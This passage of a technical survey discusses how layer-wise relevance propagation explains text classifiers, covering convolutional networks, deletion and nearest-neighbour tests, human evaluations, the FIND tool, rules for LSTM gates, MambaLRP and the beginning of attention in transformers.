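The SVM and CNN2 produce different heatmaps. For one post about space, the SVM's relevance for the class "medicine" was large for "the", "is" and "of", and negative for "sickness" and "distress". CNN2's relevance was concentrated on fewer words, mostly related to the topic. CNN2 also gave relevance to "weightlessness", which never occurs in the training posts and so has no entry in the SVM's vocabulary. CNN2 can use the word because its embedding resembles those of words that do occur there.

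*What is relevant in a text document?* attributes the sparse heatmaps to max-pooling. That can only be part of the reason, because 800 filters could in principle select every window in a 400-token post. Many filters must also have peaked at the same few places. A standard transformer has no layer that discards all but one position, so there is no reason to expect its heatmaps to be equally sparse.

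*What is relevant in a text document?* also lists the words with the highest relevance for each class across all test posts. For the space class, "spacecraft" (11.0) and "orbit" (10.8) are at the top of CNN2's list, while the SVM's list includes the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". Of the 201 occurrences of "henry" in the training data, 79.1% are in posts from the space group, so the SVM had learned to treat a frequent contributor's name as evidence. The name's high score reflects the classifier rather than an error in LRP, because the decomposition is exact for a linear model apart from the choice of how to share the bias.

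### The deletion tests

For the deletion test, Arras and colleagues used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 tokens. They computed relevance once, on the complete post, and then zeroed up to 50 word embeddings in order of relevance. They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and a random order averaged over ten runs.

A test that starts only from correct predictions cannot show whether negative relevance means anything. The researchers therefore also started from posts that the network had misclassified and checked whether deleting words would correct the error. The 2017 paper reports three versions for each of its networks:

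| Posts at the start | Class explained | Words deleted first | Expected change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True class | Most relevant | Falls |
| Misclassified | True class | Least relevant | Rises |
| Misclassified | Wrongly predicted class | Most relevant | Rises |

LRP produced the largest change in all three. For correctly classified posts, sensitivity analysis also lowered accuracy faster than random deletion. For misclassified posts with the true class as the target, it did worse than random deletion.

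The comparison with random deletion matters most for the misclassified posts. Their accuracy starts at zero and can only rise, so deleting words in any order will correct some of them by chance. LRP's advantage over random deletion is evidence that its negative scores identified words that had contributed to the errors.

The comparison with sensitivity analysis is less informative. Squared gradients are never negative, so the words with the lowest scores have almost no influence, and deleting them could hardly correct an error. The result shows that a signed score is useful, which would be true for any architecture, but it does not show that LRP's signs are better than those of another signed method. Neither paper tested the obvious competitor, Gradient×Input, which should have scored nearly the same on these networks.

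LRP and sensitivity analysis often agree on the most relevant word in a post but rarely on the top four. On 1,165 posts about space, medicine and computer graphics, the two methods chose the same most relevant word for CNN2 in 81.9% of cases, the same top two words in 42.6%, and the same top four in 4.0%.

CNN2 and CNN3 lost accuracy faster than CNN1 when the most relevant words were deleted. A filter that covers two or three words also loses part of its input when a neighbouring word is deleted, so the test does not isolate the effect of one word. Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) make this objection in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* and propose deleting internal features instead. In one experiment they summed each embedding coordinate's relevance over the whole text and set the coordinates with the highest totals to zero in every word. They used Yelp reviews of restaurants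 and shops, and a bank's reports on its customers' financial risk. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after they set 150 coordinates to zero.

| Texts | Random | Signed gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, positive | 92.7 | 96.4 | 2.1 |
| Yelp, negative | 92.35 | 98.05 | 95.65 |
| Bank reports, high risk | 98.79 | 100 | 89 |
| Bank reports, low risk | 100 | 95.18 | 6.02 |

Xiong and colleagues interpret these results as support for LRP, and the effect is large for positive reviews and low-risk customers. For negative reviews, however, LRP did slightly worse than random removal, probably because the network falls back on one default class when little evidence is left. Removing evidence then cannot change a prediction of that class, however good the ranking is. Recording the class score as well as the accuracy would help to separate the effect of the default class from the quality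 of the ranking.

Xiong and colleagues tested LRP on a task with more than two classes, using 415 correctly classified consumer complaints about bank accounts. After they removed 150 coordinates chosen by LRP, 124 complaints were still classified correctly, compared with 402 when they chose the coordinates by gradient. They then ranked the coordinates by their relevance for "bank account" minus their relevance for "credit reporting". Removing coordinates in this order moved 100 complaints into the credit reporting class, compared with 37 when they ranked by relevance for "bank account" alone. The LRP scores therefore differed between classes in a way that let the researchers steer errors towards a particular class.

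### Document vectors and the nearest-neighbour test

Relevance can also serve as a weight for summarising a document. Arras and colleagues multiply each word's embedding by the word's relevance and add up the results, or they do the same separately for each coordinate:

$$v_d = \sum_t R_t\, e_{t,d} \qquad \text{or} \qquad v_d = \sum_t R_{t,d}\, e_{t,d}$$

The coordinate-wise version is meant to let a word with several meanings contribute only the part of its embedding that mattered for the prediction. In two-dimensional projections of the vectors, posts on similar topics formed clear clusters with coordinate-wise LRP but not with equal or TF-IDF weights.

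*What is relevant in a text document?* turns this into a score for comparing models, the explanatory power index. The procedure explains each test post's predicted class, builds the document vector and scales it to length 1. Half of the vectors serve as labelled examples, and each vector in the other half takes the most common label among its $K$ nearest neighbours. The index is the accuracy of these labels, averaged over ten random splits, for the best value of $K$. For the SVM, the vector is the list of word relevances.

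| Source of the weights | LRP, by coordinate | LRP, by word | Sensitivity analysis, by coordinate | Sensitivity analysis, by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 0.8045 | 0.7792 | 0.7924 | 0.7773 |
| CNN2 | 0.8076 | 0.7847 | 0.7993 | 0.7767 |
| CNN3 | 0.8034 | 0.7793 | 0.7931 | 0.7739 |
| SVM | – | 0.7978 | – | 0.7837 |

TF-IDF weights, which require no classifier, reached 0.6816 on word embeddings and 0.7592 on word counts. The paper concludes that LRP extracts more meaning than the alternatives and that the network is more explainable than the SVM.

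The test measures how well the weighted words separate the topics. It does not measure faithfulness, because it does not check whether the classifier relied on those words. It also involves no human readers, so a high index does not mean that anyone understood the explanation better.

A further problem is that the vectors encode the classifier's prediction, because the relevance scores are computed for the predicted class. Vectors that encoded only that class would let the nearest-neighbour method roughly match the network's own accuracy of 80.19%, which is close to the best index of 80.76%. TF-IDF weights don't depend on the prediction, and this alone could explain much of their lower index.

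The linear classifier from the previous section, with weights (1.5, −1), shows how the predicted class influences the document vectors. The embedding of "good" is (2, 1) and its coordinate relevances are 3 and −1, so the coordinate-wise product is (6, −1). The embedding of "dull" is (−1, 0.5) and its relevances are −1.5 and −0.5, so the product is (1.5, −0.25). Although the two words have opposite effects on the prediction, both products have the same signs as the classifier's weights. This always happens in a linear model without a bias, because each product equals the weight times the square of the coordinate. Documents with the same predicted class are therefore pushed in similar directions. In a convolutional network, the gradient takes the place of the weight and varies from text to text, so the pattern holds less strictly, but it probably contributes to the clear clusters.

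The evidence that the network is more explainable than the SVM is also weak. The difference between 0.8076 and 0.7978 is significant only at the 0.10 level, and with word-level relevance the SVM scores higher than all three networks. The vectors also differ greatly in size, with 300 numbers for the networks and 70,631 for the SVM, which affects any nearest-neighbour search.

Xiong and colleagues repeated the word-level version on their own data. For Yelp reviews, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 72.5% with equal weights to 92.75% with LRP, but fell to 69.25% with signed gradients. For consumer complaints, LRP and gradients both raised accuracy from 25.74% to 58.38%. The same objection applies to these gains, since weights taken from a trained classifier can encode its prediction.

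### What people could do with the explanations

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) evaluated explanation methods with human participants. They trained convolutional networks, with an extra hidden layer before the output, on Amazon reviews and on abstracts of scientific papers. In one task, participants saw only the three pieces of text with the highest relevance and guessed which class the network had predicted. A confident answer scored 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong.

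Single words chosen by LRP averaged 0.13 for reviews and 0.26 for abstracts. Randomly chosen n-grams, which are runs of $n$ neighbouring words, scored 0.12 and 0.29, so LRP's words were about as useful as random phrases. Summing LRP scores over n-grams and showing the highest-scoring ones raised the averages to 0.26 and 0.44. LIME, which removes words at random thousands of times and fits a linear model to the network's responses, did far better at 0.69 and 0.70.

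The filters partly explain this result. When a filter detects "not good", LRP splits the phrase's relevance between the two words, and neither word alone conveys what the filter detected. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend always showing relevant words in context. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) also uses LRP to score n-grams in convolutional text classifiers.

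LRP's n-grams were more convincing when the network was right (0.45 for reviews) than when it was wrong (0.08). The true reasons for a wrong prediction may well look unconvincing, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the n-grams were unfaithful. In another task, participants saw evidence for and against an uncertain prediction and had to guess the document's actual class. LRP's n-grams had the highest average score for abstracts, but it was still low at 0.17.

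### FIND: switching off learned features

The tool FIND uses LRP to examine a whole model instead of one prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues treat the largest value of each filter as a learned feature and start the backward pass from that feature, not from a class score. They repeat this for every training text and collect the n-grams that receive relevance. They then draw a word cloud for each feature, with phrases that produced higher values in larger type. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

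Crowd workers look at a feature's word cloud and choose the class it suggests. If their choice differs from the class that the feature supports in the network, the feature is switched off by setting its outgoing weights to zero. The output layer is then retrained on the original data while the filters stay fixed.

LRP plays a modest part in FIND. In a network with one convolutional layer and max-pooling, the words with non-zero relevance for a feature are those in the window that max-pooling selects. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that recording the selected n-gram gives the same word cloud. FIND's results are therefore evidence that the selected n-grams describe a filter well, but they do not test how LRP divides relevance among the words.

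Each network had 30 features, and all results are averages over three networks. In the first experiment, the researchers trained the networks on very little data (500 Yelp reviews or 100 Amazon reviews) so that some features would be poor. Ten workers rated each feature, and the researchers switched off one third of the features at a time. The table shows macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight.

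| Features switched off | Yelp | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Best-rated third | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle third | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Worst-rated third | 0.743 | 0.821 |

The order matches the workers' ratings on both datasets, so people could tell useful features from poor ones. The improvement from 0.732 to 0.743 is much smaller than the variation between the three networks and may be noise.

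A more practical experiment used posts from the Christianity and atheism newsgroups. Many features for atheism detected contributors' names, such as Keith and Schneider. An average of 14.33 features were switched off based on the workers' answers. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on a separate collection of religious and atheist web pages, where those names don't help. In a model trained on clothing reviews, the workers rejected six features, and the gains on other kinds of product were below 0.01.

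The results for gender bias were mixed. One network classified short biographies as belonging to surgeons or nurses, and the researchers measured how far the error rates for men and for women differed from the overall rates. After workers rejected some of the network's features, this gap fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives, while macro F1 dropped from 0.950 to 0.934. On a dataset of abusive tweets, the same procedure widened the false-positive gap from 0.232 to 0.303. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers had kept them. When a single annotator rejected every feature that involved gendered words, the gap fell to 0.205, but macro F1 also fell, from 0.783 to 0.743.

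In the bias and web-page experiments, the researchers compared the edited networks only with the originals. Switching off the same number of features at random would have shown how much of each change came from human judgement rather than from having a smaller, retrained model.

FIND depends heavily on the convolutional architecture. In a recurrent network, no single window of words determines a feature's value, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues built each feature's word cloud from the three words with the highest and the three with the lowest LRP scores in each text. On Yelp, switching off the third of the features that people rated highest barely changed macro F1 (0.799 to 0.798), while switching off the middle third lowered it to 0.785. People evidently could not tell from the clouds which features mattered. BERT also poses a problem of scale because it has 768 features before its output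 layer, and the researchers suggest switching off whole attention heads instead.

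## Recurrent text classifiers and the problem of gates

A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. An early word can affect the output only through all the updates that follow it. The best-known type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), controls these updates with gates, which multiply one neuron's value by another's. The LRP rules described so far apply to sums, so products need a separate rule. In experiments on film reviews, the word scores were among the best with one such rule and nearly random with another. The same kind of network can also process a customer's history in an online shop.

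### How an LSTM processes a sentence

An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word: the cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which is the part of the memory it passes on. When the embedding $x_t$ of the next word arrives, the network computes three gates and a candidate $g_t$ for what to add to the memory:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i), \qquad f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)$$

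$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o), \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, so every gate value lies between 0 and 1. The network then updates both vectors, multiplying coordinate by coordinate:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. After the last word, a linear layer turns the hidden state into class scores. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second network that reads from the last word to the first, and each word's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives through the two networks.

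The epsilon rule applies to the weighted sums that begin the computation of the gates and the candidate, and to the sum of two terms that gives the new cell state. Relevance passes through tanh unchanged, so only the three products still need a rule.

### Dividing one product

Suppose a forget gate has the value 0.25, the old cell value is 4, and their product, 1, has a relevance of 1. LRP can divide relevance among the terms of a sum by comparing how much each one adds. It can't divide this product's relevance that way, because the factors don't add separate amounts. Setting either one to zero makes the whole product zero, so each seems responsible for all of it.

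Gradient×Input has this difficulty. The derivative with respect to the gate is 4, so the gate receives 0.25 × 4 = 1. The derivative with respect to the old cell value is 0.25, so that value receives 4 × 0.25 = 1. The total doubles from 1 to 2. The table compares this with three LRP rules that keep the total at 1. In the table, "signal" means the factor that is not the gate.

| Rule | Gate (0.25) | Signal (4) | Total |
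|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Split in proportion to the two values | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Signal takes all | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) proposed the last rule, which in effect treats the gate as a fixed weight, though its value differs from word to word.

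The proportional split uses the same formula as the rule for sums, so it also produces very large relevances when the gate and signal nearly cancel. If the gate is 0.25 and the signal is −0.2, the denominator is 0.05, and a relevance of 1 becomes 5 for the gate and −4 for the signal. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) needed a stabiliser of 0.2 to keep this rule numerically stable, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules. They also tested a version that uses absolute values, which cannot cancel.

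### Should a gate receive relevance?

The 2017 paper argues that the product's relevance already reflects the gate's effect. A gate of 0.25 reduces a signal of 4 to a product of 1, so the product receives a quarter of the relevance from the next weighted sum that it would receive if the gate were fully open. Giving the gate a share as well would count its influence twice.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add a mathematical argument. They write the product's relevance as a function of the two weighted sums behind it, $z_g$ for the gate and $z_s$ for the signal:

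$$\hat{R}(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g) \cdot \tanh(z_s) \cdot c$$

where $c$ is a constant. They then look for the nearest point where this function is zero and attribute relevance to whatever has to change to get there. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the only way is to set $z_s$ to zero and leave the gate alone. The gate's share is therefore zero. The signal's share is not exact, because the argument approximates the function by a straight line. For $z_s = 2$, tanh is 0.96 but the line gives 2. With a ReLU or no activation function in place of tanh, the two agree.

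The sigmoid also creates a practical problem for rules that give relevance to gates. Suppose a gate is 0.25 because a single word contributed the entire weighted sum of about −1.1. Under the equal split, the gate's relevance of 0.5 passes through the sigmoid unchanged and goes to this word. But without the word, the sum would be 0, the gate 0.5 and the product 2 instead of 1. The word therefore receives positive relevance even though it halved the product. Gradient×Input at least gets the sign right, assigning the word about −0.82, because it includes the slope of the sigmoid.

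The main objection to the signal-takes-all rule is that a gate may determine the prediction. Suppose that in "good it is not" the cell value of 4 comes from "good", and that "not" affects the network only by lowering the forget gate from 1 to 0.25. The rule gives "good" a relevance of 1 and "not" a relevance of 0. Removing "not" would raise the product from 1 to 4, so its leave-one-out score is −3. The rule correctly shows how much of the contribution from "good" remained, but the explanation omits the word that reduced it.

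*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* shows this happening in a simple game, where an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins that count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM predicted the final reward from the record of a whole game. In the paper's example game, the signal-takes-all rule gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, because the network had stored the moneybag in a way that opened the input gate for later coins. The equal and proportional splits both gave relevance to the moneybag, although a little remained in the memory cell.

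The researchers had modified this LSTM so that its gates received only the outputs of other memory cells and its candidates received only the current input. The moneybag could therefore influence the later coins only through a gate. In a standard LSTM, each word feeds both the candidates and the gates, so a word that controls a gate can still receive some relevance through the candidates. The amount depends on the trained network and need not reflect the word's effect on the gate.

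### Following relevance back through several words

The cell state is where the rule has its largest effect over time. Write $p_t = i_t g_t$ for what word $t$ adds to one memory cell, and take the review "gripping, slow, funny":

| Word | Forget gate | Old cell value kept | Added by the word | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | – | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| slow | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
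| funny | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Suppose the layers above give the final cell value of 0.6 a relevance of 3 for the class "positive". This value is the sum of 0.5 from "funny" and 0.1 from the old memory, so "funny" receives 2.5 and the old memory receives 0.5. The forget gate receives no relevance, so the full 0.5 moves back to the cell value of 0.2 after "slow". That value is the sum of −0.2 from "slow" and 0.4 from the older memory, so "slow" receives −0.5 and the older memory receives 1, all of which goes to "gripping". The relevances of "gripping", "slow" and "funny" are therefore 1, −0.5 and 2.5, which add up to 3.

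Without a stabiliser, the general formula for a text of $T$ words is

$$R_{p_t} = p_t \left( \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s \right) \frac{R_{c_T}}{c_T}$$

Each word's relevance is what it added to the memory, multiplied by all the later forget gates and by a factor that is the same for every word. The gates receive no relevance, but their values determine how much the earlier words receive. Arras and colleagues point out that the scores shrink exponentially unless the forget gates are close to 1. If every forget gate were 0.9, a word 20 steps from the end would keep about 12% of its original weight. The word's contribution to the memory shrinks in the same way, so this is not an error in LRP.

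The formula leaves out the effect of the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ on the candidate $g_t$. Part of the relevance of $p_t$ therefore belongs to earlier words, and in a real LSTM it goes back through $h_{t-1}$ into the older cell state. An early word can receive relevance both from what it left in the memory and from how it changed later candidates.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* also proposes changing the network to make it easier to explain. One version fixes the forget gate at 1, so that the memory doesn't decay, and makes every addition to the memory positive, so that contributions cannot cancel. The simplest version has no gates. Such networks may need more memory cells to solve the same task, and they don't help explain existing LSTMs.

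### Arithmetic with known answers

Arras, Osman and colleagues built two tasks where the correct relevance is clear. The network receives a sequence of numbers, two of which are marked by their position in the input vector, and must add or subtract those two. For subtraction, the first number's relevance should have a correlation of 1 with its value, the second number's should have a correlation of −1, and all other numbers should have zero relevance.

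They trained 50 LSTMs for each task. Each had a single memory cell and 17 parameters, and all solved the task almost perfectly. The table shows the average correlations and the percentage of all relevance, ignoring signs, that went to the two marked numbers.

| Method | Addition: first, second | On marked numbers | Subtraction: first, second | On marked numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98.3% |
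| Leave-one-out | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.9% | −0.26, −0.50 | 49.4% |
| LRP, signal takes all | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.95% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.29, 0.51 | 54.1% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.01, 0.10 | 18.1% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15.0% |
| LRP, absolute values | 0.07, 0.12 | 18.0% | 0.01, −0.23 | 15.1% |

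Contextual decomposition tracks a chosen word's contribution forwards through an LSTM. Only Gradient×Input and the signal-takes-all rule passed both tests. Leave-one-out probably failed on subtraction because the networks were trained only on inputs with two marked numbers and behaved unpredictably when one was missing.

The three rules that share relevance with the gates failed even on addition, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter. This is strong evidence against using them in standard LSTMs. The evidence for the signal-takes-all rule is weaker, because these networks have only one memory cell and compute a simple linear function. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that the rule's results got worse with more memory cells, perhaps because the gates then also stored the numbers' values. The researchers treat the test as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails it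 is unlikely to work on language.

### Film reviews

The 2017 and 2019 experiments used the same bidirectional LSTM, which Li and colleagues had trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The model has 60-dimensional embeddings and assigns each sentence to one of five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". Its accuracy on 2,210 test sentences was 46.3%, or 82.9% when it only had to distinguish positive from negative.

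The 2017 paper compared LRP with sensitivity analysis. On 1,849 sentences of at least ten words, the researchers deleted up to five words by setting their embeddings to zero. Deleting the most relevant words from correctly classified sentences lowered accuracy fastest when the words were ranked by LRP. LRP rankings also raised accuracy fastest when the least relevant words were deleted from misclassified sentences, a test in which sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion. Spreading the bias relevance over the inputs made LRP slightly worse. These findings match the earlier ones on convolutional networks and have the same limitation, since the only competing method, sensitivity analysis, gives scores without signs.

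LRP's most relevant words for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall". The top ten from sensitivity analysis included "broken-down" and "lackadaisical", which have a strong meaning but the wrong sentiment.

The 2019 paper added the missing comparisons. It removed up to three words from each sentence and reported the change in accuracy on a scale where random removal scores 0 and leave-one-out, measured on the predicted probability, scores 100.

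| Method | Most relevant first, correct predictions | Least relevant first, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Leave-one-out, measured on the class score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional split | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |
| LRP, absolute values | −1 | −1 |

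The signal-takes-all rule did about as well as leave-one-out on the class score, even though this test inherently favors leave-one-out. The rule also clearly beat Gradient×Input. These two methods would have been nearly identical on a plain ReLU network, so this is one of the first results on text to show that LRP can add something beyond the simpler method. The arithmetic task did not separate them because both passed it.

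The same paper measured how LRP distributes relevance in negated phrases. The researchers combined negating words with 50 positive words and averaged the relevances over 213 pairs that the network classified as negative. For the class "negative", the average was 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word. In three-word phrases such as "never very good", the averages were 2.74 for the negation, −0.34 for the intensifier and −2.00 for the positive word.

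Negations therefore receive relevance in a standard LSTM, even though gates receive none. This answers the strongest version of the objection, that a negating word might disappear from the explanation. But 2.5 may not be the right amount, because it leaves out whatever the negation did through the gates. The researchers also selected the examples, keeping only the five negations that turned at least 40% of positive words negative ("neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor") and then only the pairs that had turned negative.

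The heatmaps can also help explain mistakes. The network classified "it never fails to engage us" as very negative, and LRP assigned most of the relevance to "fails". When the researchers tried shorter sentences, the network classified "fails to engage us" as very negative too, but "never engages us" only as negative. They concluded that the strong sentiment of "fails" had outweighed "never".

### Stitched documents and verb agreement

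Tests that delete words leave broken sentences. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) introduces two tests that avoid this. The first shuffles sentences from different documents, joins them ten at a time and has a network classify each hybrid. If the network classifies a hybrid as a post about electronics, the word the explanation method ranks as most relevant should lie in a sentence from an electronics post. The documents were Yelp reviews, which are positive or negative, and 20Newsgroups posts.

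In the second test, a network receives the beginning of an English sentence from Wikipedia and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the link provided by the editor above", the verb must agree with "link", although "editor" is closer. When the prediction is correct, the subject should be the most relevant word.

Poerner and colleagues tested five architectures and used the signal-takes-all rule for LRP. The table gives the LSTM results, showing how often each method's top word was in the right place.

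| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 70% | 22% | 27% |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 67% | 25% | 63% |
| Gradient×Input | 81% | 59% | 73% |
| Leave-one-out | 74% | 60% | 86% |
| LIMSSE | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| DeepLIFT | 94% | 78% | 85% |
| LRP | 91% | 79% | 86% |

LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, fits a linear model to the network's responses to thousands of short pieces of the text. It was the best method on most hybrid documents. But its pieces are at most six words long, so it cannot detect a link between a verb and a distant subject, and on the subject-verb test it barely beat always choosing the last word before the verb (66%). DeepLIFT, which is related to LRP, measures contributions relative to a baseline input, and here it also treated gates as weights. LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent across tasks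 and architectures.

The results for the convolutional network support the explanation for LRP's advantage over Gradient×Input. On that network the two methods scored the same to the nearest per cent, 86% on Yelp hybrids and 89% on newsgroup hybrids. They differed only on the networks with gates. On the LSTM, the difference was largest for ordinary newsgroup posts in which people had marked the relevant words. LRP's top word was one of them in 74% of posts, compared with 14% for Gradient×Input.

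The expected answers in both tests are imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue to a plural verb although it is not the subject. Random words score 70% on the Yelp hybrids, so the newsgroup and verb tests are more informative. All the tests evaluate only the top-scoring word, not the sizes or signs of the other scores.

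Ancona and colleagues had earlier found that LRP did worse than Gradient×Input on an LSTM for film reviews, but they treated the gates like any other neuron in the backward pass. Their result is evidence against treating gates this way and provides little evidence about the signal-takes-all rule.

### The same problem in state-space models

Transformers replaced LSTMs in most text applications, but gates have returned in a newer family of recurrent models. *Mamba* (2023) introduced an architecture whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Its core is a state-space model, which updates a state vector $h_t$ with each input $x_t$ and computes an output $y_t$:

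$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In Mamba, the matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current input, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. $A_t$ acts much like a forget gate. According to *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), the successor Mamba-2 multiplies the old state by an input-dependent decay factor between 0 and 1.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started with Gradient×Input and looked for the places where it breaks conservation. They found three:

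- **The SiLU activation function.** It computes $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, which is a product of the input with its own sigmoid. For $x = 2$ the output is 1.76, but Gradient×Input assigns 2.18. The repair treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, which gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76.
- **The state-space model.** The input affects the output both directly and through $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$. The repair treats these matrices as constants, just as the LSTM rule treats gates as weights.
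- **The output gate.** Each block multiplies the output of the state-space model by a second function of the input, so relevance doubles as in the worked example. The repair gives half to each factor.

A programmer marks the constant parts in the code and then computes Gradient×Input as usual. The sum of the relevances came much closer to the output score, and the remaining gap was due to biases.

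The tests covered four text datasets and models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers removed words from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, and scored each method by the area between the two curves. MambaLRP had the highest score throughout. These are the results for the largest model:

| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.04 |
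| Gradient×Input | −0.04 | −1.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 |
| Best attention-based method | 0.45 | 5.33 |
| LRP without the three repairs | 0.82 | 5.31 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 |

Gradient×Input was no better than random here, although it had done fairly well on LSTMs. MambaLRP takes about as long to compute as Gradient×Input. For the smallest model, it takes 0.43 seconds per text, compared with 22.8 seconds for integrated gradients.

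The researchers also tested leaving out one repair at a time on the film reviews. Without the state-space model repair, which treats the input-dependent matrices as constants, the score fell from 1.978 to 0.577, so this repair matters most. Leaving out the SiLU repair made little difference (1.943).

The output gate is the interesting case, because the equal split had failed completely in LSTMs. In Mamba it was the best option:

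| Treatment of the output gate | Score on film reviews |
|---|---|
| Half to each factor | 1.978 |
| No repair, relevance doubles | 1.721 |
| Signal takes all | 1.577 |

A difference between the two kinds of gate could explain this. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid, which is 0.5 when its weighted sum is zero, so a word that closes the gate can receive relevance with the wrong sign. Mamba's output gate is a SiLU, which is zero when its weighted sum is zero and has no upper limit. It behaves more like a second signal, so ignoring it discards information. The best rule for a product thus seems to depend on what its factors do. The same choice of rule arises for attention in transformers, which also multiplies quantities that depend on the input.

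The table also shows that conserving relevance doesn't guarantee a better score. The signal-takes-all rule conserves relevance at the output gate and the unrepaired version doesn't, but the unrepaired version scored higher.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP to check whether a model had found the right evidence in a long text. They hid the sentence "The passkey is 6300" among irrelevant ones and asked for the passkey. In one example, the text also contained "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the correct answer, but MambaLRP assigned the relevance for its last digits to the room number. A test that only counted correct answers would have missed this. Changing the room number and asking again would show whether the model had relied on it.

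## Rules for attention, normalisation and position in transformers

Transformers multiply input-dependent quantities together in every layer, so they raise the same problem as LSTM gates of how to divide a product's relevance between its factors. They also rescale their internal vectors and need extra information about word order. The basic rule does not cover any of these operations.

A transformer keeps one vector per token and updates it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. A skip connection around each part adds its input to its output. The epsilon rule propagates relevance through these additions and the weighted sums, and relevance passes through activation functions unchanged.

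*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early application, used LRP to measure the contribution of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Its backward pass stopped at the layer under study, which avoided part of the difficulty but meant that it produced no scores for words.

### What an attention head computes

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token $j$, it compares the query of $j$ with the key of every token $i$ and then averages the values:

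$$s_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ji} = \frac{e^{s_{ji}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{s_{ji'}}}, \qquad o_j = \sum_i p_{ji}\, v_i$$

Here $q_j$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the query, key and value, and $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The middle step, the softmax, turns the logits $s_{ji}$ into positive attention weights $p_{ji}$ that add up to 1.

For example, an attention head might have two tokens and single numbers in place of vectors. The query is 1 and the keys are 1.39 and 0, so the logits are also 1.39 and 0. The softmax gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the values are 1 and 3, the output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If this output is also the model's score, its relevance is 1.4.

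### Why Gradient×Input loses the total

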